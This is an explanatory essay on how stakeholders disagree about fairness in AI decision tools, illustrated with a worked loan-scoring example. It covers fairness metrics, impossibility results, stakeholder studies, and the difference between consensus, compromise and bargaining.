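# Stakeholder Conflict and Negotiated Agreement in AI Fairness

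## Fairness decisions in AI and the people involved

Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide whom to lend to, treat, hire or investigate. People who work on AI fairness examine whether these systems treat people as they should, and what to change when they do not. They have no agreed standard to check a system against. In *AI Fairness in Practice* (2023), a workbook for British civil servants, Leslie, Rincón and colleagues note that the English word "fairness" alone has dozens of interpretations. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin report in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) that machine learning researchers have added more than twenty formal definitions.

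The people who build, run, regulate or are affected by an AI system often disagree about what would make it fair. On one view, this disagreement is normal and the parties have to work out an agreement among themselves. Curto and Comim (2023) turn this view into a working procedure in *SAF*.

All of these people are stakeholders, a term for anyone who affects the system or is affected by it. Curto and Comim count company staff as well as people outside the company. They pay special attention to groups that have historically faced discrimination, but also include members of dominant groups whom the system affects.

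### A loan tool and its parties

In consumer lending, for example, a bank uses a tool to estimate the chance that an applicant will default (fail to repay), based on the size of the loan and the applicant's income, debts, job and past repayments. If the estimate exceeds a cut-off, the tool flags the applicant and the bank refuses the loan. The tool's errors can lead the bank to refuse someone who would have repaid or to lend to someone who will default.

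A missed default costs a lender much more than wrongly flagging a good borrower. Suppose a £10,000 loan earns £1,500 in interest over its life, and a borrower who defaults leaves £8,000 unpaid. One missed default then wipes out the interest on five good loans, so a bank that considers only profit will accept several wrong flags to avoid it. Wrong flags become more expensive when they fall mainly on one group. Hurlin and colleagues point to the legal and reputational risk, and to the criticism Apple drew over credit limits that were reportedly much lower for women than for comparable men.

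The applicants are the decision subjects, the people the system helps to make decisions about. An applicant who is wrongly flagged can lose a home or a business. The damage may also last, since a refusal can cut off the cash a person needs to become creditworthy, as Fang, Chen and Ansell observe in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026). But leniency can hurt applicants too. When the system fails to predict a default, the borrower is left with a debt they cannot pay, and Hurlin and colleagues think the total psychological and economic harm is likely to be much greater than the harm of a refusal. An applicant who wants the loan and a debt adviser who has seen what default does to people could well disagree about whose interest a lenient tool serves.

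The developers, who may work for the bank or sell to it, are responsible for the tool's accuracy. Repayment records show them the defaults the tool missed but few of its wrong flags, because the bank never learns which of the people it refused would have repaid. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) describes the resulting gap between the accepted applicants, whose records developers often use to build a model, and the full range of people the model then scores. A developer can lose a contract over missed defaults but hear nothing about wrong flags until somebody complains.

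A regulator has reasons to care about both errors, because many missed defaults weaken banks and wrong flags concentrated in one group may amount to unlawful discrimination. The risk of discrimination led the European Union to class credit scoring as high-risk in its AI Act.

Regulators can change what they regard as discrimination, though. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. From 1977, the rules under the Act also recognised disparate impact, which let an applicant challenge a policy that was neutral on its face but fell harder on a protected group without a legitimate business reason. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes those rules, dropped that test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), arguing that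 the Act's text contains no language about effects. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal and adopted it unchanged.

The new rule took effect on July 21, 2026, as the law firm Cooley notes in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. On October 29 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued to stop it. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, sets out their case for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them together with the Legal Defense Fund: credit discrimination persists, partly in forms that AI-based products disguise, and the rule removes a main defence against it. So a bank whose tool flags one group twice as often, through innocent-looking data, faces a different legal question in late 2026 from the one it faced a year earlier, with no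 change in the tool. (Home loans are a partial exception, since the Supreme Court has upheld disparate-impact claims under a separate law, the Fair Housing Act.)

### What there is to decide

Before anyone can call the loan tool fair, somebody has to settle at least six things:

- whether to build it at all
- which features it may use
- which groups to compare
- which fairness metric to apply, meaning a numerical test of whether the tool treats groups or individuals alike in some stated respect
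- what fairness threshold to set, meaning the largest gap on that metric that still counts as fair
- what remedy to offer the people it turns down

In Curto and Comim's procedure, stakeholders consider whether the system should be built before any design work begins. They must feel free to conclude that nobody needs it, in which case the developers should drop it. Leslie and colleagues give the example of live facial recognition that picks out suspects at public events. People from heavily policed communities may object to the whole project, and lowering the error rate would not address that objection.

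Features are the pieces of information that go into the estimate. Even if a sensitive feature such as sex is left out, income, sector and employment history together can reveal it. When Hurlin and colleagues tested scoring models for fairness on a set of retail borrowers, the models that used gender failed. Most passed without gender, but some of the highly non-linear ones still failed.

Someone must also choose what the tool predicts. Leslie and colleagues recount how a hospital system used past spending to measure medical need. Minority patients had spent less than equally ill patients in the majority because they lacked access and trust, so the system scored them as needing less care. A lender might define "default" as one payment three months late or as a debt written off for good, and each definition would count different people as defaulting.

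The choice of groups depends partly on law and partly on what the records contain. In another example from the same workbook, a model invited patients to cervical screening by selecting people whose records said "female". The database had no field for sex recorded at birth, so the model missed eligible transgender patients who had changed the entry. Similarly, a lender cannot compare groups that its data do not distinguish.

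US lenders must already give a refused applicant the specific, principal reasons for the decision. Fang and colleagues argue that these reasons are less useful to some groups than to others if those groups must make larger changes to gain approval. In their example, one refused applicant needs $200 more income to be approved and an otherwise comparable applicant needs $400. In mortgage data, they found that refused women needed larger changes than refused men, even where the model passed the usual fairness tests. Training the model to narrow that difference cut it by more than half, with modest changes in predictive performance. A bank could also let refused applicants request a review by a loan officer, but this helps only those who know to ask.

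### Counting the errors

Fairness metrics are calculated from simple counts. In this example, there are 200 applicants, 100 aged 25 or over and 100 under 25. *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) used the same age cutoff in a study of credit ratings. The numbers below are invented.

| Applicants | Flagged, would default | Flagged, would repay | Not flagged, would default | Not flagged, would repay |
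|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 aged 25 or over | 12 | 4 | 8 | 76 |
| 100 aged under 25 | 27 | 9 | 13 | 51 |

A "positive" here is a flag. True positives are applicants the tool flags who would default, 12 in the older group and 27 in the younger. False positives are applicants it flags who would not default, 4 in the older group and 9 in the younger. False negatives are applicants it does not flag who would default, 8 in the older group and 13 in the younger. The base rate is the share of a group that would default regardless of what the tool does, which is 20 of the 100 older applicants and 40 of the 100 younger ones. A real bank lends to nobody the tool flags, so it could observe only the two right-hand columns and would have to estimate the rest.

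### Fairness between groups

Group fairness means that the tool treats groups alike by some such measure. The simplest version, demographic parity (also called statistical parity), requires the tool to flag the same share of each group, regardless of who would repay. The tool fails this requirement because it flags 16 of 100 older applicants and 36 of 100 younger ones.

Equal false-positive rates require the tool to wrongly flag the same share of the people in each group who would repay. It wrongly flags 4 of the 80 older applicants who would repay (5%) and 9 of the 60 younger ones (15%), so a younger applicant who would repay is three times as likely to be refused.

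Equal predictive value compares how often the tool's flags are right for each group. Of the 16 older applicants with a flag, 12 would default, as would 27 of the 36 younger ones. Both rates are 75%, so the tool passes. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that some writers also ask for equality among people without a flag. The tool fails this stricter version because about 90% of the older applicants it lets through would repay, compared with 80% of the younger ones. The parties disagree partly because a lender and an applicant could give opposite answers about whether this tool is fair and both be truthful, and partly because no realistic tool can pass certain combinations of tests.

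Conditional statistical parity requires a tool to flag the same share of each group among people who match on a feature that everyone accepts as a legitimate ground for lending, such as repayment history. Suppose 20 of the older applicants and 60 of the younger ones have missed a payment, and the tool flags 8 and 24 of them. It flags 40% of each group, so it meets the requirement for these applicants. Among those with clean records, it flags 8 of 80 older applicants (10%) and 12 of 40 younger ones (30%), so it fails. Whoever chooses the matching feature has a large influence on the result.

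The names of these tests can mislead because Luo and colleagues, like Hurlin and colleagues, count a good credit rating as the positive. Their equal opportunity test is the same as equal false-positive rates for a tool that flags defaults. Their predictive equality test compares the share of defaulters whom the tool fails to flag (8 of 20 and 13 of 40 in the example), and equalized odds requires both equal opportunity and predictive equality. Their outcome test compares repayment among the applicants who pass.

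The threshold sets how close the two groups' approval rates must be. US employment guidelines from 1978 treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate as evidence of adverse impact, and Luo and colleagues cite the same figure, 0.8, as a threshold for demographic parity. The bank approves 84% of older applicants and 64% of younger ones, a ratio of 0.76, so its tool falls just short of 0.8 but would be fair to someone who had argued for 0.75.

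Hurlin and colleagues prefer to test statistically whether a gap could have arisen by chance. If 16% of one group and 36% of another are flagged, the gap is statistically significant at the usual 5% level with 100 people in each group, but not with 25.

Every figure so far also depends on the cut-off. If the bank flags only applicants with a higher estimated risk, all the counts change. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* points out that tests on yes-or-no decisions evaluate the model and the decision rule together. A test called sufficiency uses the score itself and requires that applicants with the same score be equally likely to repay, regardless of group.

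### Subgroups and individuals

A tool can pass a fairness test for sex, or for age, and still treat some combination of the two badly. Subgroup fairness applies the same metrics to the combinations. Suppose each age group is half women, and the 52 flags fall on 24 younger women, 12 younger men, 2 older women and 14 older men. Women and men then receive 26 flags each, which satisfies demographic parity by sex, but the tool flags 48% of younger women and 4% of older women. Luo and colleagues point out that the number of combinations grows, leaving little data for each. In a subgroup of five people, one flag more or less changes the rate by 20 percentage points.

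Individual fairness concerns how the tool treats each person rather than each group, and it usually means treating similar people alike. Consistency measures this. Luo and colleagues compare each applicant with the five others most similar to them. If the tool flags an applicant and only one of those five, her score is 20%, and the tool's score is the average over all applicants. Someone must first decide what makes two applicants similar, and a borrower with an irregular income may disagree with a bank about that.

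Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same decision had they belonged to another group. Luo and colleagues measure it as the share of people whose result stays the same when the protected feature is changed in the data. If switching the age group of all 200 applicants changes 10 decisions, the score is 95%. A tool that does not take age as an input automatically scores 100%, even if it relies on features correlated with age.

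Leslie and colleagues use a more demanding definition of the idea, based on what would have happened in the closest possible alternative world. If a 23-year-old were 40 in that world, they would probably also have a longer credit history and a different job, and people can reasonably disagree about which of those changes belong in the comparison.

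## Why stakeholders disagree about what is fair

Stakeholders can disagree about the loan tool for several reasons at once. No tool can pass every fairness test they might set. They hold different values, and each tends to judge in their own favour. They may also dispute the facts, or whether the bank should use such a tool at all. Discussion can resolve some of these causes but only clarify others.

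### Tests that no tool can pass together

Suppose the bank scores 1,000 older and 1,000 younger applicants. As before, 20% of the older group and 40% of the younger group would default. In both groups, the tool flags 75% of the people who would default, and 60% of the people it flags would default.

| | Older applicants | Younger applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 200 | 400 |
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
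| Flagged, would default | 150 | 300 |
| Flagged, would repay | 100 | 200 |
| Share of good payers flagged | 12.5% | 33.3% |

A younger applicant who would repay runs more than two and a half times the risk of a wrongful refusal. An equation in Chouldechova (2017), *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why. Call the base rate p, the share of defaulters the tool flags TPR (true-positive rate), and the share of flags that are right PPV (positive predictive value). In a group of N applicants, the tool correctly flags TPR × p × N people. For each right flag it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which at 60% means two wrong flags for every three right ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p) × N people who would repay gives the false-positive rate:

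FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For the older group this is 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.75, or 12.5%. For the younger group it is 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.75, or 33.3%. The last two terms are the same for both groups, so the difference in base rates produces the whole gap.

The bank could try to cut the younger group's rate of wrong flags to 12.5%, which allows only 75 wrong flags. If it still catches 300 defaulters, 80% of its flags on younger applicants will be right, against 60% for older ones, so a flag will no longer mean the same thing for both groups. The bank would also need better information about younger applicants to drop 125 wrong flags without losing a right one. If it instead keeps 60% of its flags on younger applicants right, it will catch only 28% of the younger defaulters and lend to nearly 290 of them, up from 100. It could also equalise the rates, without helping anyone, by wrongly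 refusing another 167 older applicants.

A dispute over criminal justice made this problem famous. In May 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, was biased against Black people. Among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, answered that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants and found that both claims held. Because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, a tool that met Northpointe's standard could not also meet ProPublica's. A large gap remained even at the higher cut-off for "high risk" that some critics of ProPublica's analysis preferred.

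A similar result holds for the scores themselves, before anyone chooses a cut-off. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* (Raghavan, 2024) explains Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's theorem about three conditions. The score should be calibrated in each group, so that 15% of the people with a score of 15% default. People who would repay should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who would default.

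These conditions clash because the two groups default at different rates. If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of defaulters in it. If good payers score x on average and defaulters score y in both groups, then a group with default rate p must satisfy p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which rearranges to x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). The left side is the same for both groups, but the right side is 0.25 for the older applicants and 0.67 for the younger ones.

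The conflict disappears if both groups default at the same rate, or if the tool predicts every case perfectly (x is then 0 and y is 1). Under Chouldechova's equation, the tool can miss some defaulters as long as it never flags a good payer, because its false-positive rate is then zero in both groups. Neither kind of accuracy is realistic in lending. Raghavan notes that even coming close to all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

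Replacing the tool with loan officers would not remove the conflict, because the theorem also covers human predictions. A bank could give the tool only cases chosen so that equal shares of both groups would default, and leave the rest to its officers. The tool could then pass every test on its own cases, but the bank's decisions as a whole would still face the same conflict.

Discussion cannot change these results, but it can stop a lender and an applicant from accusing each other of hiding the truth when each has correctly reported a different column of the same table. They can then discuss which errors matter more to them.

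### Different values

People can accept every figure in the table and still disagree about which ones matter. Someone who puts equality first may want the bank to approve the same share of applicants from each group. Another person may think that loans should go to those who need them most, and a third that people earn a loan by paying their bills on time. *Negotiating AI fairness* (Gibin, Krasanakis and Grumodas, 2025) cites an earlier study of an algorithm for sharing out donated food. Its stakeholders disagreed about whether efficiency, equality or equity should guide the sharing, and about how to assess the recipients' need.

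Stakeholders also disagree about whether a tool should correct for past injustice. A group that banks refused loans for decades may now have fewer savings and default more often, and a calibrated tool will report that higher risk accurately. Raghavan says that many specialists in risk assessment think a tool should give the decision maker accurate information and leave the correction of injustice to others. Opponents reply that such a tool carries past discrimination into new decisions. Davis, Williams and Yang, whose work Raghavan discusses, propose "algorithmic reparation", in which a hiring tool would deliberately give higher scores to women, trans and non-binary applicants in fields where they have been underrepresented. An employer who thinks that only present ability should count would consider those scores unfair.

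Scholars also disagree. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that unequal error rates do not make an algorithm unfair, because even one that ignores group membership and makes the best possible predictions can produce them. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman objects that calibration concerns what a decision maker believes, while fairness concerns what they do. She looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which indicates how the decision maker weighs the two kinds of harm. In the table, the tool wrongly flags 100 older applicants and misses 50 older defaulters, while the figures for younger applicants are 200 and 100. The ratio is two to one in both groups, so the tool would pass Hellman's test despite the large gap in false-positive rates.

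Some disagreements follow people's roles. Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Responsible AI*, held separate workshops with six loan officers and six data scientists from an Italian bank and gave both groups 1,000 real, anonymised loan decisions to examine. The loan officers mostly asked whether similar people got similar treatment and whether each applicant could afford the loan. One saw no reason to treat a person who could afford a loan differently for a car than for healthcare. The data scientists preferred group metrics, and one asked how anybody could tell that two people were similar. Both groups thought it unfair to use gender or citizenship, but age was more contentious.

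Nakao and colleagues also found that the two groups' needs were "surprisingly similar", but this refers to the information each wanted from a tool for checking fairness. The study involved twelve people from one bank, so it is hard to tell whether the groups held different values or just had different jobs, since loan officers know applicants as individuals and data scientists see them as rows in a dataset. If the jobs explain the difference, the groups might resolve much of it by spending an afternoon on each other's work.

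In child-maltreatment screening, a wrong flag can send investigators to a blameless family, and a missed case can leave a child in danger. In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2021) had social workers and parents examine a tool's predictions group by group and case by case. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), summarizing the study in *I think this is fair*, say that participants chose among three group metrics and tended to prefer the same one for every protected feature.

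Luo and colleagues' own participants were less consistent. The researchers recruited 30 people without AI expertise to stand in for loan applicants. Their analysis covers the 26 who judged the credit-rating model by its outcomes, and leaves out the four who cared about whether it used the right information to assess what people could afford. In individual sessions of nearly two hours, participants chose which of the model's features to protect, which fairness metric to apply to each and how large a gap to allow.

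Twenty of the 26 participants used different metrics for different features. Between them, the participants picked 19 of the 20 available features. Fifteen wanted to check for bias based on whether an applicant had registered a telephone number, while five left gender off their lists. Counterfactual fairness was the most popular metric, and nobody chose demographic parity, which AI experts use widely. For four of the most common pairings of feature and metric, the average gap participants would accept was between 3% and 6%, far stricter than the 20% the four-fifths guideline allows.

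Everyone in this study had the same role, so their disagreements cannot come from a difference between lenders and borrowers. But the study recruited participants through social media and university channels, and most were under 30, so the counts are a poor guide to how common each view is among the public.

Gibin and colleagues also found little enthusiasm for demographic parity, which requires equal shares of positive results across groups. They worked on MAMMOth, a European Union project on bias in AI, with groups at risk of discrimination, including migrants, ethnic minorities and women at risk of social exclusion. When stakeholders ranked the quantities a financial tool should equalise, they put the true-positive rate first. Demographic parity mattered less to them, both in finance and in identity checks.

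The project also interviewed 29 experts, most of them social or computer scientists. One, who had run workshops with lenders and people whom a lending system might affect, said that the lenders wanted AI to be systematic, while the bank's clients wanted it to be compassionate and consider their personal history. A bank can do some of both, for example by sending borderline cases to a loan officer, but its decisions become less systematic as it makes more exceptions for personal history.

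People given the chance to define their own fairness criteria often go beyond existing metrics. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, asked 18 people what fairness in credit rating meant to them and helped them turn their answers into measurable criteria. The participants produced 47 criteria, 15 of which used an existing metric unchanged. Of the other 32, 8 combined existing metrics, 6 measured outcomes in new ways, and 18 set rules for the process, mostly about how the model may use certain features. One participant wanted credit history and savings to count, gender and age to have no influence, and credit history to outweigh everything else.

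Rules about the process can interfere with tests of outcomes. Half of the participants wanted the developers to leave certain features out of the model, and one asked why anyone should collect data on gender at all. Without that data, the bank could not compare the error rates for women and men. All eight combined criteria required the model to pass every part at once, which is difficult because some metrics conflict. Two participants paired counterfactual fairness with demographic parity, one of which nobody chose in *I think this is fair*.

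Talking can help people find out what they value. In *I think this is fair*, 10 of the 26 participants changed their priorities during the session, although they worked alone, unlike the groups in *EARN Fairness*. There is less reason to expect that understanding each other will lead people to agree. Raghavan sees no consensus among specialists after years of debate. Parties whose values still differ after a good discussion will have to give something up or find another way to decide.

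### Judging in one's own favour

In one MAMMOth workshop, a migrant expected AI to rate them lower than an equally qualified person because of their status. Another respondent felt comfortable with AI decisions because he was "an educated white young male". Both may have been right about how AI would treat them. But people also tend to call a system fairer when it decides in their favour, which is why Luo and colleagues did not tell participants in either of their 2026 studies how the model would rate them. Real applicants know whether the bank refused them, so they may disagree with lenders more sharply than these studies suggest.

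Researchers need to assign people to sides at random to separate the effects of self-interest from those of values and experience. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review a series of such experiments in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*. Pairs of students read the same 27 pages of evidence from a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. In each pair, one student was randomly assigned to represent the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each privately guessed what a judge had awarded and wrote down what they considered a fair settlement. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a sum. Delay cost both sides money, and if they reached no agreement, the payment was the judge's award.

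The students earned a bonus for an accurate guess, yet those on the motorcyclist's side guessed about $14,500 higher on average than those on the driver's side. Their idea of a fair settlement was also about $17,700 higher. Pairs whose guesses were further apart were less likely to settle. Both sides had the same evidence and the students were assigned to them at random, so the role itself must have changed what they thought was fair.

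Another experiment varied when the students learned their role. When they knew it before reading the evidence, 28% of pairs failed to agree, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Both groups had the same reasons to bargain hard, which suggests that many of the failures came from reading the evidence with a side already in mind.

The researchers then tried telling students about the bias, but this did not help much because the students expected to find it in their opponent and not in themselves. Asking them instead to list the weaknesses in their own case cut the share of pairs that failed to agree from 35% to 4%, and the gap between the two sides' guesses from about $22,000 to less than $5,000.

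Babcock and Loewenstein found the same tendency outside the laboratory, in pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Asked to name comparable school districts, the unions listed districts with higher average salaries than the boards did. Strikes were more likely where the two lists differed more. People who argue about a fairness metric face a similar temptation, because they also have to choose a comparison and can usually find a respectable one that favors their side.

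These results suggest that parties negotiating over a loan tool could choose the metric and the threshold before anyone sees how each group fares, and could begin by listing the weak points in their own position. The bank's manager would list the good payers whom the tool refuses, and a campaigner for easier credit would list the borrowers whom a lenient tool leaves in debt. The experiments are only a rough guide, because most of the evidence comes from students who had a few dollars at stake and a single sum to settle. Still, they suggest that the way people prepare for a discussion can reduce this cause of disagreement, while ordinary argument may not.

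### Disputed facts

The impossibility results depend on base rates, and people can dispute those too. Suppose half of the younger group's 400 defaults happen because the bank charges new customers higher fees. Without the fees, 20% of each group would default, and the tool could in principle pass every test. An applicants' group might believe this explanation and the bank might not. They could settle the dispute by waiving the fees for some randomly chosen new borrowers and counting the defaults a year later.

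The bank could fill the gap in its records on refused applicants by lending to a small random sample of those it would normally turn down. It would lose money on some of these loans, so the parties would have to agree on who covers the losses.

Data on reoffending are harder to correct because they usually count arrests, which depend on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes. If officers patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will appear more likely to reoffend. Raghavan cites Blum and Stangl, who found that when certain kinds of bias distort the data, requiring equal error rates can make a tool more accurate. Two people could therefore support the same metric for different reasons, one because they think it is just and the other because they think it corrects for faulty data.

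Parties may also think they disagree when they are using the same word to mean different things. Computer scientists often use "bias" to mean a skew in the data, as Gibin and colleagues explain, while sociologists trace it to inequalities that existed before anyone collected the data. If a developer says they have removed the bias and a sociologist says it is still there, both may be right. The word "explanation" causes similar confusion. A computer scientist may offer an approximation of how the model works, while an applicant refused by a bank wants to know what information it used and what they can do about the decision.

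People in different positions also overlook different things. In the same project, members of the public wanted decisions to be flexible, which neither group of experts mentioned. The computer scientists worried whether a system would withstand unexpected conditions, which the public did not mention. Neither side had rejected the other's concern, so sharing information could be enough to resolve this difference.

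### Disputed purpose

Parties can reduce some conflicts over error rates by changing what happens to people who are flagged. Chouldechova analyzes a simple sentencing policy with one penalty for defendants rated high-risk and another for the rest. The difference in average penalty between two groups equals the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in the groups' rates of high-risk ratings, so bringing the penalties closer together narrows the gap between the groups.

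The same calculation applies to loans. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs a good payer £1,000. If the false-positive rate is 12.5% for older good payers and 33.3% for younger ones, the average cost is £125 for the older group and £333 for the younger, a gap of £208. If the lender charged flagged applicants £100 more for a loan instead of refusing them, the gap would fall to about £21. The false-positive rates would be just as unequal, but the errors would do much less harm.

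A high risk score may even bring a person extra support. US federal courts, for example, use a tool called the Post Conviction Risk Assessment to direct efforts to reduce reoffending. Raghavan describes a proposal by the legal scholar Sandra Mayson to treat high risk generally as a sign that someone needs support. A bank could similarly offer flagged applicants a smaller loan and free debt advice. People who cannot agree on how to distribute wrongful refusals might find wrongful offers of advice much easier to accept. Discussion helps here because the parties can come up with an option they did not have when they began arguing about metrics.

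Reducing a system's bias is less likely to win over someone who rejects its purpose. Several of the experts whom Gibin and colleagues interviewed argued that an unbiased system can still be unfair if it serves an unfair end. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt, whom Raghavan cites, opposes prediction in policing and criminal justice because he believes punishment should depend on what people have done, not on what they may do next. Equal error rates would not answer his objection, since people would still be punished for what they were predicted to do, even if the tool were perfectly accurate.

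Lending is a harder case for this argument, because someone has to estimate whether the borrower will repay. But an applicant may accept that estimate and still object to a machine making it, or to a lender using it to set the price of an emergency loan. Many participants in the MAMMOth workshops and survey wanted a human to make the final decision. If the bank has already ruled out that option, or dropping the tool, a meeting about thresholds gives these people nothing to negotiate. The city of Amsterdam ran into this problem when representatives of welfare recipients opposed its fraud-detection algorithm outright.

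## Consensus, compromise and bargaining: what "acceptable to all" can mean

Suppose the bank, a group representing younger applicants and a debt adviser meet to decide how much the loan tool's error rates may differ by age. The tool wrongly flags 33.3% of good payers under 25 and 12.5% of older ones, a gap of about 21 percentage points. The applicants' group wants to close the gap, and the bank wants to keep the tool as it is. They settle on a limit of 10 points, which the bank can meet by flagging fewer younger applicants and accepting more defaults.

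People might call this result a consensus, a compromise or a bargain. Each implies something different about what the parties think of the limit and whether they would keep to it if they no longer had to.

### Degrees of assent

The limit would have unanimous support only if all three parties thought it was a good rule and wanted the bank to adopt it. Consensus requires only that everyone assent, though some may have reservations. The debt adviser might voice concern that the limit will let too many people borrow money they cannot repay, but still agree to it because the current tool turns away too many people who could repay.

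Organisations that write technical standards require even less agreement. Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), an entry in an online vocabulary of electrical engineering, gives their usual definition: general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The definition also requires an attempt to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. The debt adviser could therefore oppose the limit without preventing a consensus if she stopped pressing the point, if it was a minor one, or if she did not speak for an important interest. The last condition is a weakness because a bank could override a small group by deciding that it was unimportant, even if the tool harmed that group most.

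The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, works by "rough consensus". In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, Resnick (2014) advises its chairs to ask whether anyone cannot live with a proposal, and why, rather than whether everyone is happy with it, since somebody will always prefer another. The group must answer each objection but need not give way to it. If someone is still unsatisfied after the group has seriously considered the point, the chair can declare rough consensus, and the objector can appeal. Rough consensus does not depend on how many people are on each side, so five people with a good, unanswered objection can hold up a proposal that a hundred others support.

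This works best for objections that have technical answers. Resnick wants the group to find out whether an objector has spotted a real fault or merely dislikes the design. The debt adviser's worry does not fit either description. Engineers can test whether software fails under heavy traffic, but no test will show how many unpayable debts are worth one wrongful refusal. A chair who declares that the group has answered the adviser is making a value judgement, and the parties would have to trust the chair to make it.

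Some standards bodies expect objectors to explain themselves. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) asks anyone voting against a draft to give reasons and, if possible, wording that would resolve the objection. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, discount a national body's vote against a new project if it comes without a written justification (ISO/IEC, 2026). In the loan talks, the adviser might offer to drop her objection if the bank capped the size of loans to people near the cut-off, which would give the others a proposal to negotiate over. Such rules are less helpful to a person who feels that the tool is wrong but cannot name a remedy.

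### Agreement that hides objections

The Open Group's *Overcoming Challenges*, a guide from another standards body, warns that unanimity can result from fear, coercion, an unusually eloquent speaker, failure to understand the alternatives or impatience. The organisation may therefore let a proposal pass with up to two people against it, which also stops a single person from blocking the rest. Resnick describes a minority that still considers a proposal deeply flawed but runs out of energy and tells the others to do what they want. A chair who is only looking for agreement may mistake this capitulation for consensus.

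False consensus is an apparent agreement that hides objections people did not feel free to press. The applicants' representative might stay silent because the bank funds her organisation, or because nobody has explained what a false-positive rate is. The minutes would look the same as those of a real consensus. To tell the two apart, somebody would have to find out what she would have said if she had felt free to speak, perhaps by asking her in private.

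### Bargains and compromises

Parties can strike a bargain without agreeing on what is fair. Each accepts because the deal is better than its fallback, which is what it would have without a deal. Margalit (2006), in *I. Indecent Compromise II. Decent Peace*, illustrates this with the biblical story of Abraham buying a burial place from Ephron. He supposes that the site is worth 450 silver shekels to Abraham and 200 to Ephron. Any price in between leaves both better off, but Abraham wants a low price and Ephron a high one. They settled on 400, which gives Ephron four-fifths of the 250-shekel total gain from the sale.

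The philosopher Margalit calls any deal in this range a compromise only in an "anemic" sense. Even a price of 450, at which Abraham concedes everything, would qualify. In a full or "sanguine" compromise, both sides make concessions to break a deadlock, neither coerces the other, and the deal shows some recognition that the other side's point of view is legitimate. Margalit treats these features as marks of a clear case, and not every case has all of them.

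For the 10-point limit to be a compromise of this fuller kind, the bank and the applicants' group must each accept less than they think right. Each will also compare the deal with total victory. The bank may believe it could have waited until the campaigners lost interest, and the group may believe it could have won in court. Margalit thinks this comparison is one reason people accuse those who compromise of surrender. Another is that we tend to see our own concessions as real sacrifices and think little of the other side's.

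Sometimes the main concession is to describe the dispute differently. Jews and Muslims both claim sovereignty over the Temple Mount in Jerusalem. Margalit argues that if they agreed to treat the dispute as one about the use of the site, the hardest part would be over, because they could share its use. Offering flagged applicants a smaller loan has a similar effect, because it replaces a yes-or-no decision with an amount the parties can negotiate.

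Stakeholders can also trade one issue for another. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagines two people, Bill and Jack, who swap possessions. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, which are worth 8 units of satisfaction to him, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife worth 20. Jack values what he gives up at 4 and what he gets at 9. Both gain because they value the objects differently. A bank that cares most about speed and a group that cares most about borderline cases could make a similar trade by agreeing to approve clear cases automatically and send the rest to a loan officer.

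Resnick thinks trading objections in this way has no place in consensus. If two engineers each agree to stop criticising the other's flawed design, the final product contains both flaws. The loan talks could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the group has evidence that the bank's records undercount good payers, and the bank has evidence that the group's remedy will not work. If both agree to drop their objections, the deal will leave both problems unsolved and harm future applicants.

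### Agreeing for different reasons

People can also support the same agreement, each for their own moral reasons. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) contrasts this with a modus vivendi, which he compares to a treaty between two hostile states. Each state keeps to the terms because breaking them would not benefit it, and each is ready to pursue its own aims at the other's expense if conditions change. In the sixteenth century, for example, Catholics and Protestants both held that a ruler should uphold the true religion and repress heresy, so any toleration they accepted could last only until one side became dominant.

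In an overlapping consensus, people with opposing religious or moral outlooks support the same conception of justice, each for their own moral reasons. One may believe that true faith has to be free, while another may follow a philosophy that prizes individual liberty. Rawls's test is whether they would still support that conception if their own side became dominant. He had in mind the principles behind a country's main institutions, but the test is also useful for smaller agreements, such as a limit on errors in one bank's software.

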